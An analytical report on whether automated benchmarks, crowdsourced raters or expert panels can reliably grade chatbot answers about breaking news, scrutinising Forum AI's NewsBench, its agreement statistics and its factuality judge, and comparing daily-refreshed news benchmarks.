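# Can automated benchmarks and crowdsourced raters evaluate AI on novel events?

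## The claim and what is needed to test it

AI evaluation means giving an AI system tasks and grading what it produces. Much of it uses questions with long-settled answers, such as an algebra problem or the capital of a country. News is harder to grade because the event may be hours old and the evidence still coming in. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* cites a Reuters Institute finding that 6% of users in dozens of countries turn to a chatbot for news each week, twice the share of a year earlier. Software, members of the public and specialists can all grade chatbots' answers about news, but people in the field disagree about which graders to trust.

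Forum AI, a company that sells evaluation by experts, strongly favors domain experts for judging AI on novel events. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* claims that automated benchmarks have no framework flexible enough for events without precedent, and that crowdsourced raters who lack knowledge of the subject are "often as confused as everyone else". An automated benchmark is a set of test questions for which software scores the AI's answers, either against an answer key (the answers counted as correct) or by written rules. Crowdsourced raters are people whom an evaluator recruits in large numbers, usually online and regardless of what they know. A domain expert has long professional experience of the subject.

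Forum AI grants that benchmarks work very well where the truth is settled, because software can check whether a model extracted the right date or identified the right person. It also accepts that large pools of raters do well on qualities that anyone can see, such as whether an answer is coherent. The company sees problems when grading calls for judgement. One of its examples is an answer about nuclear negotiations with Iran, where the grader has to know the strongest form of each competing argument. Another is an answer about civilian casualties in a war, where the grader has to tell verified facts from provisional reports and from figures that one side has an interest in spreading. Forum AI argues that the typical rater lacks the background for either task, and that a match with a target answer is poor evidence that the reasoning was sound.

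### Who makes the claim

Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor who later ran news at Meta, founded Forum AI with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety at Meta. In October 2025 they announced a $3 million seed round, as Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* reported. The venture firm Lerer Hippeau led the round, and the venture fund of the AI search company Perplexity also invested. For a monthly fee, Forum AI draws on a network of more than 500 experts to assess how clients' AI systems handle subjects such as geopolitics and mental health. The experts include the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, the former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy and the historian Niall Ferguson. Forum AI pays some of its experts and has given others equity. Others, Axios wrote, take part because they think being cited by chatbots helps their reputations.

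Forum AI's customers are AI labs, enterprises and government contractors, according to HumanX's 2026 conference biography, *Campbell Brown*. The company's second product is analysis that its experts supply when major news breaks, as TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* reported. In Forum AI's account of why they built the company, the founders say the experts often do this within minutes. So Forum AI can earn money from a breaking story both by grading chatbots' answers about it and by selling the expert commentary that the chatbots lacked.

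The company, its investors and any expert who holds equity gain if buyers believe that cheaper graders cannot do the job. This financial interest doesn't show that the claim is false, since people often go into business because they believe in something, but it makes evidence from researchers with no financial stake more important. Forum AI makes a similar argument about AI developers, who it says cannot be trusted to evaluate their own models.

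Moreover, the company mostly delivers software. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* concedes that human experts do not scale and are not available around the clock, and describes an automated grader that imitates them. NewsBench, the company's benchmark for news answers, also uses a machine to apply standards written by experts. The objection to automated benchmarks must therefore be to tests whose questions, answer keys and rules were fixed before the event, or written without help from people who know the subject, rather than to machine grading itself.

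### Ways of grading an AI answer

Suppose an earthquake strikes overnight, the civil protection agency announces 41 deaths, and a user asks a chatbot how many people have died. The simplest way to grade the reply is to put "41" in an answer key and have a program look for it. Government evaluators treat this sort of test as standard. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as automated when no human directly judges whether each answer is correct. Automated grading is attractive because the same program can grade ten thousand answers from six models in the same way.

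Simple matching can misgrade replies. A program that searches for "41" will fail a reply that says "forty-one" and pass one that says officials deny a toll of 41. To grade accurately, the program has to detect when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, and the best tools for that are language models, which are also the kind of system being tested.

Human raters do not have this difficulty with wording. They may be crowd workers or domain experts, and may grade by overall impression or with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For the earthquake, a rubric might award one point for the official figure, another for its source and another for a warning that rescuers are still digging. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines a rubric as a grading framework that evaluators develop with domain experts. A lot of automated grading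 therefore already includes some expert judgement, and people often disagree about how much it should include and at what stage.

RAND, the American research institute, describes expert grading as too slow and expensive for evaluation at scale. The usual alternative is an AI judge, a language model that reads an answer, often along with a rubric, and grades it. RAND criticises this method too, because existing AI judges can be biased and can disagree with experts, especially in specialised fields. To test a judge, an evaluator compares its verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts the evaluator treats as correct. A calibrated AI judge is one whose instructions have been adjusted until its verdicts match gold labels supplied by experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI does this. Experts label a set of answers, and a senior expert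 settles disagreements. Engineers then revise the judge, but not the standards, until its agreement with the experts stops improving or reaches the level that human experts achieve with one another.

Official guidance is fairly modest about what these methods can do. In January 2026, along with a draft for comment, the American standards agency NIST issued *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which recommends such tests particularly where time, expertise or resources are short, and adds that they cannot serve every purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who decide to automate tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score easily, and may end up measuring a stand-in for the quality they care about. In the earthquake example, the number of deaths is easier to score than whether the chatbot conveyed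 how provisional that number was, so a team in a hurry may leave the second out.

### Questions about this morning

A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to some date, called the knowledge cutoff. An event after that date is novel to the model, which could not have learned about it in training. Without other help, the model can only decline to answer a question about such an event or produce a plausible guess.

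Chatbots get round this by retrieval, which means searching the web or a store of documents for material to use in the answer. The system turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns some pages, and the model reads them and writes a reply. Each step can go wrong. If the chatbot puts the toll at 12, the search engine may not have indexed the agency's announcement yet, or may have ranked an older bulletin above it. A newspaper may have printed a mistake, or the model may have taken the wrong number from the right page. A grader who marks the reply wrong learns that the system failed but little about which part of it did, so a score on today's news measures the whole system rather than the language model alone.

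Models sometimes raise their benchmark scores by looking up the answers online, so guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests switching off internet access unless the task needs it. Questions about this morning's events do need it, because a chatbot has no other way to find the right answers.

Graders also need to know when the chatbot answered. A toll of 41 may be correct at nine in the morning and out of date by noon. A grader who checks the reply next week, when the final toll is 300, could mark down a chatbot that reported everything known when it answered. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives its fact-checkers the date of each response so that they judge claims by the information available at the time. This solves the problem of hindsight, although a date may be too coarse for a story that changes by the hour.

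### Two distinctions

Forum AI's phrase about events that have never happened before can be read literally to cover all news, including every new election result, or more narrowly to cover only unfamiliar kinds of events. In this report, a recent event is a novel event of a familiar kind, such as an election result or a storm. Months before an election, an evaluator knows what people will ask, which authority will publish the result and how a close race tends to unfold. An unprecedented event is a novel event of a kind with no close precedent, such as the first months of a new pandemic, when even the useful questions are unclear. The distinction is a matter of degree, since a new pandemic resembles earlier ones in some respects, and an election in which a candidate dies on polling day is less familiar than most.

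The other distinction is between checkable facts in an answer, such as a date or a death toll, and qualities that call for judgement, such as whether the answer presents uncertainty fairly. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that evaluators have to break up broad targets in this way before they can measure anything. In the case of misinformation, one of their examples, an evaluator can assess factual accuracy from a model's output but needs a study of human readers to learn whether anyone would believe it.

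Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of question.

| | Checkable fact | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent event** (an election result) | Who won the seat, and by how many votes? | Is it clear from the answer how firm an early projection is? |
| **Unprecedented event** (the first months of a new pandemic) | How many deaths had the health ministry reported by Friday? | Is it clear from the answer how little anyone knows about how the disease spreads? |

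Forum AI's claim could easily be false for the vote count and true for the spread of the disease. Once the electoral authority publishes the count, anyone can add the winner and the margin to an answer key within minutes, and a rater with no knowledge of politics can look them up. For the disease, somebody has to decide how to describe the uncertainty fairly while virologists are still arguing about it. A rubric from the last influenza season might reward the wrong things, a lay rater might prefer the more confident answer, and an expert might carry over assumptions from a different virus.

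The remaining cells are less predictable. A rubric that worked for early projections at one election might work as well at the next, which would let a benchmark grade a judgement. A numerical answer can also depend on a judgement. The ministry's count for Friday is a fact about what the ministry published, but any count of the people the disease had killed by Friday depends on whom doctors tested and what they wrote on death certificates. Forum AI's example of casualty figures in a war is similar, because the hard part is deciding whose number to believe. Even a large experiment on one cell is therefore weak evidence about another.

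### Measures of agreement

Most experiments on this subject compare one rater's verdicts with another's, or a grader's verdicts with the gold labels. Two measures are common in these experiments.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would give. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would lead one to expect. The formula is

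alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A small example, the same size as the one that opens Klaus Krippendorff's *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), shows why the correction for chance matters. Two raters mark ten chatbot answers as flawed or sound. They agree that one is flawed and seven are sound, and they disagree on the other two. They therefore agree on 80% of the answers, and observed disagreement is 0.20. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two verdicts differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all twenty. Since 4 verdicts are "flawed" and 16 are "sound", that probability is 2 × 4 × 16 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.34. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.41.

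That is much less impressive than 80%, because two raters who call nearly everything sound will agree most of the time even if they don't read carefully. If the raters had agreed that four answers were flawed and four were sound, and split on the other two, raw agreement would still be 80% but alpha would rise to 0.62. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

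F1 scores a grader against gold labels. It combines precision, the share of the grader's flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the grader catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose an AI judge checks 100 answers, of which 20 contain a factual error according to the gold labels. The judge flags 25 answers, 15 of them correctly. Precision is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. Recall is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. F1 is 0.67.

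A judge's F1 score depends heavily on which answers the evaluator counts as cases. For example, a judge that passes all 100 answers in a test is useless. If the evaluator counts the 20 errors as the cases, the judge catches none and its F1 is 0. If the evaluator counts the 80 sound answers as the cases, the judge's precision is 0.80, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.89. A high F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the cases were.

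Alpha and F1 are not interchangeable. When Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts decide whether the sources in chatbot answers were state-controlled media, the experts reached an alpha of 0.69 on the test set, while the AI judge reached an F1 of 0.97 against the experts' consensus. The alpha measures how well the two experts agreed before they settled their differences, and the F1 measures how closely the judge matched the labels afterwards, so the higher figure does not show that the judge outperformed the experts. As Wilde and colleagues specify, the F1 is an average over both verdicts that gives more weight to the more common one. Neither number establishes that the labels are correct, because raters can agree on the same mistake.

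### The parts of the claim

Forum AI's sentence contains two assertions, and the case for hiring experts depends on a further one. They need different evidence.

One claim is that automated benchmarks cannot adapt to novel events. If this means that no benchmark could adapt, a single one that did so at a useful speed and with sound scoring would refute it. A weaker reading is that the benchmarks in common use do not adapt. Many researchers with no stake in Forum AI would accept something close to that. Weidinger and colleagues, for instance, say that static benchmarks, whose questions stay fixed, are poorly suited to understanding how AI systems perform in use. But the limits of static benchmarks don't settle whether someone could write new questions as the news arrives, or whether software could grade judgements and not just facts.

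Forum AI claims that people without domain knowledge judge such answers badly, though it says only that raters are "often" confused. The claim is also about individuals, since it concerns what the median rater can recognise. A group may do better than its median member if the members' errors differ and cancel out. A fair test therefore has to examine pooled verdicts as well as individual ones, and specify whether raters may search the web, as a conscientious reader would.

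The third premise is that domain experts do better than benchmarks and crowds. It is separate from the other two because benchmarks, crowds and experts might all fail on an unprecedented event. Forum AI asserts this premise and goes further, suggesting that its experts reason better than current AI systems about complex political questions, which it describes as probably its most ambitious claim.

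It is also the hardest of the three to test. In most studies of AI grading, the gold labels come from experts. If a correct verdict is defined as agreement with experts, crowds and uncalibrated AI judges can at best match the experts, and no result could show the experts to be wrong. A real test needs a standard from outside the panel, such as facts that came to light later or forecasts that events have since confirmed or refuted. Such a standard is usually available within weeks for a death toll, but may never be available for judging whether an answer was fair about what nobody yet knew.

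## The case for expert panels and the benchmark built on it

Forum AI argues that the hardest questions people ask about the news call for judgement, which depends on knowing the subject. In its view, crowds and ordinary AI judges don't know the subject well enough, so experts have to set the standard. Forum AI built NewsBench on this argument and described the work in two papers. The same five people, all affiliated with the company, wrote both papers, so the validation figures are the company's own.

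### Why Forum AI wants experts

Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises Forum AI, wrote the company's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. It begins with a weekend when American and Israeli warplanes struck Iran and millions of people asked chatbots what was happening. Hall found that most of the answers were measured. But when the company asked ChatGPT why the two countries had bombed Iran, the entire answer relied on reporting by Al Jazeera. Other answers covered every side so carefully that they risked leaving readers with no clear idea of what was happening.

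A grader who simply counts viewpoints will discourage one-sided answers on contested issues but encourage false balance on settled ones. Hall wants chatbots to present each position at its strongest when an issue is contested, and to be decisive when the evidence points one way. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of issue it is before grading the answer, and a list of correct names and dates doesn't include that decision.

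The Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) makes a related complaint. It reports OpenAI research which found that common tests encourage overconfidence, because many are multiple-choice and reward a model for guessing rather than declining to answer. On a breaking story, "nobody knows yet" is often the best reply. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a model can only gain by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Software can apply the second rule as easily as the first, so this is a good objection to many existing tests but not to automated grading.

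Goldfarb and colleagues draw on psychological research on expertise to link judgement to knowledge. They write that a novice might judge an AI answer about a medical condition by its tone or length, whereas a clinician will check whether it gets the urgency right, separates established from contested treatments, and is only as confident as the evidence allows. Forum AI makes the same case for news, saying that its experts know which sources are authoritative in a given context, which claims an argument depends on, and when a neat answer misleads. It also wants different kinds of expert on each panel. For a disputed military strike, a former policymaker would interpret the official signals, an investigative journalist would separate first-hand reporting from recycled claims, and an academic would supply the history.

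Some of the research that Goldfarb and colleagues cite is less favourable to experts. Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s, and later reviews of many studies, showed that simple mechanical rules often beat clinicians who relied on unstructured judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues accept this and conclude that expertise is most reliable when experts turn it into explicit procedures. That is a reasonable reading, and it explains why the company asks its experts to write rules instead of grading every answer. They also cite Kahneman and Klein on the need for regular feedback, and Tetlock on the failures of long-range political prediction. Neither source gives much reason for confidence in expert judgement about events without precedent.

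The case against crowds has much less support. Goldfarb and colleagues say that non-specialists cannot reliably judge whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound, but they offer no experiment to test this. Neither paper compares a crowd's grades with experts' grades on the same answers, so NewsBench cannot show that a crowd would have graded them worse. The company does have an experiment to support its case against ordinary AI judges. It worries that two language models may agree that an answer is balanced when no specialist would.

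Forum AI also wants outside experts because it distrusts AI developers' tests of their own models. Goldfarb and colleagues add that regulators can require evaluations but rarely know enough to design them. Forum AI uses no anonymous raters because it believes people with public reputations are harder to pressure. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but a former Cabinet official may set the standards for answers about policies they made. The company is also not fully independent of the firms it grades, since AI labs are among its customers.

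### From interviews to an automated judge

Forum AI says that an evaluator of political answers must be independent, expert, able to work at scale, and fast enough for breaking news. Human panels don't meet the last two requirements, so the company has people do the slow work once and uses software to repeat it.

Goldfarb and colleagues began by interviewing senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors. The interviews took several hundred hours and covered several subject areas, including news. The interviewers showed the experts real AI answers and asked what they noticed, what they would compare each answer with, and what would have changed their minds. Experts from different professions followed a broadly similar order. They first settled what kind of response the question deserved, then looked at how the model had handled the question's assumptions, then checked for marks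 of quality specific to the field, and finally judged the answer as a whole.

A small group of the company's own experts drafted standards from the transcripts, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater to explain the verdict. They revised the drafts using concrete examples until outside experts could apply them consistently. The resulting news standards cover three subjects.

- For source quality, the judge puts each cited source into one of six types (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal) and decides whether a state controls it. RT and Xinhua count as state-controlled, while the BBC, which has public funding but editorial independence, does not. A formula from the experts turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100.
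- For factuality, the judge extracts the checkable claims from an answer and verifies each one. A single false claim is enough to fail the answer.
- For neutrality, the judge follows a flowchart that first sorts the question by type. If a user asks for an argument in favour of one position, a chatbot that supplies it is neutral and one that refuses is not. If the question contains a false premise, the chatbot must correct it without overcorrecting. When an answer fails, a second flowchart decides whether it leans left, right or neither, by American standards.

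The launch post illustrates the neutrality standard with two prompts, one asserting that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. Forum AI reports that ChatGPT failed both because it agreed with each prompt, and that Grok failed both because it took the same side each time. A grader who saw only one response from each model could easily have missed the problem.

Once the standards exist, a second group of specialists, mostly different people, labels real chatbot answers. Candidates for the panels first complete exercises on cases that the company has already scored and on ambiguous ones. The specialists work without seeing one another's verdicts. When two of them disagree, a senior expert usually decides. If it seems that reasonable people would never resolve the disagreement, the company consults a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. Goldfarb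 and colleagues concede that giving each item a single label discards ambiguity that may matter, and they plan to record it in future. The loss could be serious for novel events, because an answer's main virtue may be that it presents an open question as open.

From this point the standards stay fixed and engineers adjust only the judge. Ordinary code handles tasks that need no judgement, such as adding up scores, and a language model does the rest. The engineers focus on improving how the judge applies the standards where it agrees least with the experts, and a person inspects the judge's working after every change. They then test the judge on labelled items they did not use to adjust it. The neutrality judge runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the judges for political lean and source quality run on OpenAI models. Anthropic and OpenAI also make two of the four chatbots in the benchmark,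 and Wilde and colleagues do not report whether the judges agree with the experts equally well on answers from every company's chatbot.

NewsBench has 3,135 prompts, of which 1,072 concern current events. Experts wrote 86 of those 1,072, or 8%. The benchmark also uses real questions from forums and social media, and synthetic prompts that fill gaps in coverage. Using these sources seems sensible, because a former intelligence director is unlikely to phrase a question the way most users do, but it means the experts contributed mainly to the grading rules and very little to the choice of questions.

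Wilde and colleagues replace roughly 500 prompts a month to keep up with events. Even if every new prompt went into the current-events set, replacing that whole set would take about two months. Forum AI says it aims to evaluate on the timescale of breaking news. A monthly refresh is too slow for that, although the company could run the finished judge on a new question the same day. The company keeps its prompts private so that developers cannot train for them. It also keeps the full neutrality flowcharts private, so outsiders cannot test whether other experts, or other people, would apply them the same way.

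### How well the experts and the judges agree

Goldfarb and colleagues propose that experts should reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 with one another, and that the judge should then reach an F1 above 0.70 against the experts' agreed labels. Macro F1, unlike weighted F1, gives each verdict category equal weight. The results on the held-out test items are below.

| Standard | Alpha between experts | Judge's weighted F1 | Judge's macro F1 | Judge's raw agreement with gold labels |
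|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 79% |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 97% |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 86% |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 78% |
| Factuality | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 74% |

The last column is the judge's weighted recall, which equals the share of items on which the judge and the gold label match.

Source type, state control and neutrality meet both thresholds. Political lean falls just short on agreement between experts, partly, according to Goldfarb and colleagues, because it has three possible verdicts instead of two. Factuality falls far short on agreement, with even the top of the 95% confidence interval for its alpha (0.26 to 0.51) well below the company's minimum. On factuality, the judge passes on weighted F1 but narrowly fails on macro F1.

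In Forum AI's own data, experts agree far more about whether an answer is neutral than about whether a claim is supported, and the judge's verdicts also match the experts' more closely on neutrality. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the company's view that benchmarks do best on settled facts. One likely reason is that the neutrality standard comes with a detailed flowchart, and people who follow the same flowchart will tend to reach the same verdict, whether or not it captures what neutrality is. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

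Wilde and colleagues attribute the trouble with facts mostly to how strictly specialists judge them. For example, one chatbot wrote that most states openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists can read the same evidence and still disagree about whether it justifies "most". This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that many ordinary sentences combine checkable facts with judgement.

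According to its launch post, Forum AI adjusted its judges until they reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. That matches the raw agreement on neutrality, but the simple average of the five standards is 83%, and agreement on factuality, which many readers would assume matters most in news, was 74%. The post doesn't break the figure down by standard, so readers can't tell that 86% overstates how well the judge checks facts.

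### Judges with and without expert guidance

The company's main evidence that ordinary AI judges fall short is an experiment on source quality. Goldfarb and colleagues gave two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a short description of the task and asked each to build its own system for rating sources. The agents saw example questions, answers and citations, but no expert labels. Each agent ran its system, looked at the output and revised the system once. Both systems used a scale from 1 to 5, but the scales differed. The researchers then compared the two systems with a judge that used the experts' standards, also built on Claude Code.

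Because the systems used different categories, the researchers measured how closely each one matched the experts. Spearman's rho compares rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Cohen's kappa, like alpha, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

| Measure | Claude with expert guidance | Claude alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of individual sources (rho) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
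| Detection of bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (rho) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on whole answers (points out of 100) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The guided judge did best on every measure, and on bad sources the unguided Claude system was barely better than chance. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that capability alone is not enough to recover the experts' standards.

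That is well supported as a statement about matching these experts, but it doesn't show that the guided judge graded sources better. The researchers scored all three systems against labels that experts had produced under the company's standards, and only the guided judge had access to those standards. For this test, a source was "bad" if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence. An unguided agent that accepted an investment bank as a source on interest rates would have lost marks, even though Forum AI itself says that commercial citations are not automatically a problem. The kappa of 0.03 may therefore reflect a different definition of a bad source as much as an inability to spot one.

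The comparison was also uneven because engineers revised the guided judge repeatedly, while the agents had one round of revision. So when Goldfarb and colleagues write that iterative prompt engineering does not close the gap, they claim more than their experiment shows. They call the comparison preliminary and plan to study more closely what the expert input contributes. It would help to give an unguided agent the written standards without the expert labels, or to give it standards written by thoughtful non-specialists. It would be better still to use a measure that none of the competitors helped create, such as how often claims from each source later turned out to be true.

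Two other details limit what the experiment can show about novel events. First, even the guided judge agreed only loosely with the experts on which whole answers had good sourcing (rho = 0.37), and users read whole answers. Second, the experiment tested source quality, which Goldfarb and colleagues describe as the easiest of their three subjects to encode. Whether a state controls RT doesn't depend on the day's news. Much of the expertise involved could be written down in advance as a list of outlets, which is the kind of thing an ordinary automated benchmark handles well. The company has published no similar comparison for neutrality or factuality.

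### The factuality judge

Wilde and colleagues say that their factuality judge is better at confirming supported claims than at identifying false ones, and that it tends to reject too much. Their figures allow an estimate of how much. The test set had about 300 claims, and by design 20% of them were unsupported. Let *s* be the share of supported claims that the judge correctly accepts and *u* the share of unsupported claims that it correctly rejects. The macro recall is the plain average of the two, and the weighted recall takes account of how common each kind of claim is:

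(*s* + *u*) ÷ 2 = 0.75

0.8*s* + 0.2*u* = 0.74

Solving these gives *s* ≈ 0.73 and *u* ≈ 0.77. The judge therefore rejects about 27% of the claims that the experts accepted. Out of 300 claims, it catches 46 of the 60 unsupported ones and wrongly flags 64 of the 240 supported ones, so 46 of its 110 flags, or 42%, match the gold labels. The published precision figures fit slightly better if the true share of unsupported claims was about 24%, in which case 47% of the flags match. On either assumption, the experts accepted most of the claims that the judge flagged.

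With an alpha of 0.39 and about a fifth of the verdicts negative, two specialists would agree on roughly 80% of claims. If two specialists labelled each claim, as with the other standards, and a senior expert stepped in only when they differed, the gold label would match both specialists on that 80% and exactly one of them on the rest. The average specialist would then match the gold label about 90% of the time, against 74% for the judge. This comparison favours the specialists, because they helped to set the labels, but it still suggests that the judge is not yet as good as a single expert at checking facts.

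The company responds with a senior fact-checker's review of more than 200 cases in which the judge had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. The fact-checker found that in 60% of them the judge was right, or the case was ambiguous and the claim had an identifiable problem. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some were still in place. Wilde and colleagues add these cases to the flags that already matched the gold labels and conclude that about 85% of the judge's flags were correct or defensible.

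The test figures don't quite produce that 85% total. If 42% of flags match the labels and 60% of the rest are defensible, the total is 77%. If 47% match, it is 79%. About 62% would have to match to reach 85%. The review may have used a different mix of claims, since the held-out test set contained only about 60 disputes of this kind and the fact-checker looked at more than 200.

The difference between 77% and 85% matters less than the reply's concession about the gold labels. The experts' label was wrong whenever the fact-checker sided with the judge, and too definite whenever the fact-checker found an ambiguity. The company can defend its software this way only by admitting that its specialists missed things the software caught. Wilde and colleagues combine the two kinds of case in one figure, so readers can't tell how often the experts were plainly mistaken. The review also covered disagreements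 in only one direction. Checking claims the judge had accepted might have revealed errors that both the judge and the experts missed.

A larger puzzle is that the judge labels only 0.85% to 4.3% of claims false in the main results, depending on the chatbot. A judge that rejected 27% of sound claims would flag at least a quarter of all claims. ChatGPT's answers contained about 14 claims on average. If the judge's errors were independent, it would pass an entirely accurate answer of that length only about once in 80 attempts, but it passed 91% of ChatGPT's answers.

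So the error rate in use must differ from the error rate on the test set. The test claims may have been unusually hard. The full system might also include a further check, or require more evidence to call a claim false than the test required to call it unsupported. Wilde and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. The gap affects how far anyone can rely on the published scores, because one claim judged false fails the whole answer. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of sound claims would fail about a quarter of accurate 14-claim answers.

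### An automated benchmark after all

Forum AI's complaint about automated benchmarks seems to apply to NewsBench, which is itself automated. Its launch post describes 12,542 "expert-judged responses", but AI judges did the grading, and experts looked at only about 2,500 items for calibration and testing. The company also fixes the standards before it runs the AI judges, so many of the events they grade responses about happen after the standards are set.

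The strongest argument for using expert panels on novel events is that their expertise is in the standards, which can stay the same while the prompts change monthly. A rule that a chatbot must distinguish verified casualty figures from claims by a government with a stake in the conflict could have been written years before the strikes on Iran, and would have applied on the first night. Newsrooms likewise cover breaking news using rules on attribution and anonymous sources that were written long before the Iran story.

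This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original claim. If sound general standards let software grade answers about new events, automated benchmarks can adapt, and the argument is about who should write the standards. Forum AI would say experts, and may well be right. But its experiments compare expert-written standards only with the two hurried attempts by coding agents.

The answer also works better for some rules than for others. The rule that a chatbot should correct a false premise applies unchanged to a question about this morning's explosion, but the grader still has to know that the premise is false, and can't learn that from interviews conducted last spring. An experienced foreign correspondent might at least know whom to doubt. An AI judge has to find the evidence itself, from much the same web pages as the chatbot it is grading.

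Forum AI refers the hardest cases to its panel of senior experts and its own leadership rather than relying on software alone. This could be very useful for an unprecedented event, but only if the case is recognised as hard. The automated judge may give a confident but mistaken verdict on a new kind of event, and nobody may think to refer it. Forum AI's account of the system gives no figures for how many cases reach the panel or how often the panel overrules the judge.

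There is a little evidence on how well the standards apply to new material. Agreement between experts was lower on the held-out items than on the calibration items for four of the five standards: it fell from 0.93 to 0.69 for state control, from 0.79 to 0.72 for neutrality, from 0.68 to 0.65 for political lean and from 0.47 to 0.39 for factuality. Agreement on source type rose from 0.82 to 0.83. The confidence intervals overlap, and state-controlled sources were rare in the test set, so chance could account for the falls. The held-out items also did not necessarily cover new kinds of event. A more demanding test would freeze the judge, wait for an event that its designers had not foreseen, and have specialists grade the first day's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. NewsBench already takes in new prompts every month, so the company could run this test without building anything new.

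## The case for automated tests written after the event, before it, or about invented events

A fixed set of questions cannot test AI on novel events for long. Developers train each new model on more recent text, so an event that was novel to last year's models is often familiar to this year's. The questions may also leak into the training data, which lets a model score well by remembering the test. Defenders of automated benchmarks generally accept this, but reply that software can write questions from today's news, or ask about events that haven't happened yet or that somebody made up.

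### How fixed tests go stale

RealTimeQA, which began in 2022, took multiple-choice questions each week from English-language news quizzes such as CNN's. In *NEOQA* (2025), Glockner, Jiang and colleagues used it to measure how quickly such questions lose their value. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo questions from June 2022 to September 2024 without any news articles. The model was noticeably better on the older questions, which it could answer from memory. Its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although OpenAI gave its knowledge cutoff as December 2023. Glockner and colleagues suspect that training data from some sources stops earlier than the official date. If so, evaluators can't rely on a published cutoff to identify which events are novel to a model.

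Daily Oracle, the benchmark that Dai, Teehan and Ren introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), shows how much difference memory can make. Each day, language models turn six news articles into questions phrased as predictions. The tested models' average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% for news from the start of 2020 to 51.7% for news from September 2024. Half the correct answers are "yes", so guessing would score 50%. Dai and colleagues counted refusals to predict as wrong answers, which may explain some of the fall. Letting the models read earlier news articles could raise their accuracy but didn't stop the decline.

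Keeping a benchmark current takes continuing work. Dai and colleagues compared ten time-sensitive datasets, including their own, and classed only three as continuously updated. Forum AI's complaint is therefore fair about many existing benchmarks. New questions also make it harder to track progress, as Glockner and colleagues point out, because a higher score next month may only mean that the news was easier. An evaluator can still compare chatbots by giving them all the same questions on the same day.

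### Questions from the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on news stories for two weeks in February 2026. Each day their software collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC News services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service in the language of the articles, each with five possible answers. The researchers had it base the wrong answers on common mistakes, such as a nearby number or the right quotation from the wrong person. The chatbots answered the questions at the same time with web search switched on, and a program checked which option each had chosen. The test produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

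Ideally, a chatbot would need the day's reporting to answer the questions. One asked which city had hosted the second round of American-brokered peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. Another asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in Kanpur, India.

Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. According to Suzgun and colleagues, the best systems on RealTimeQA scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the newer test covers fresher news. The table also includes a smaller experiment with questions that contained false premises.

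| Chatbot | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

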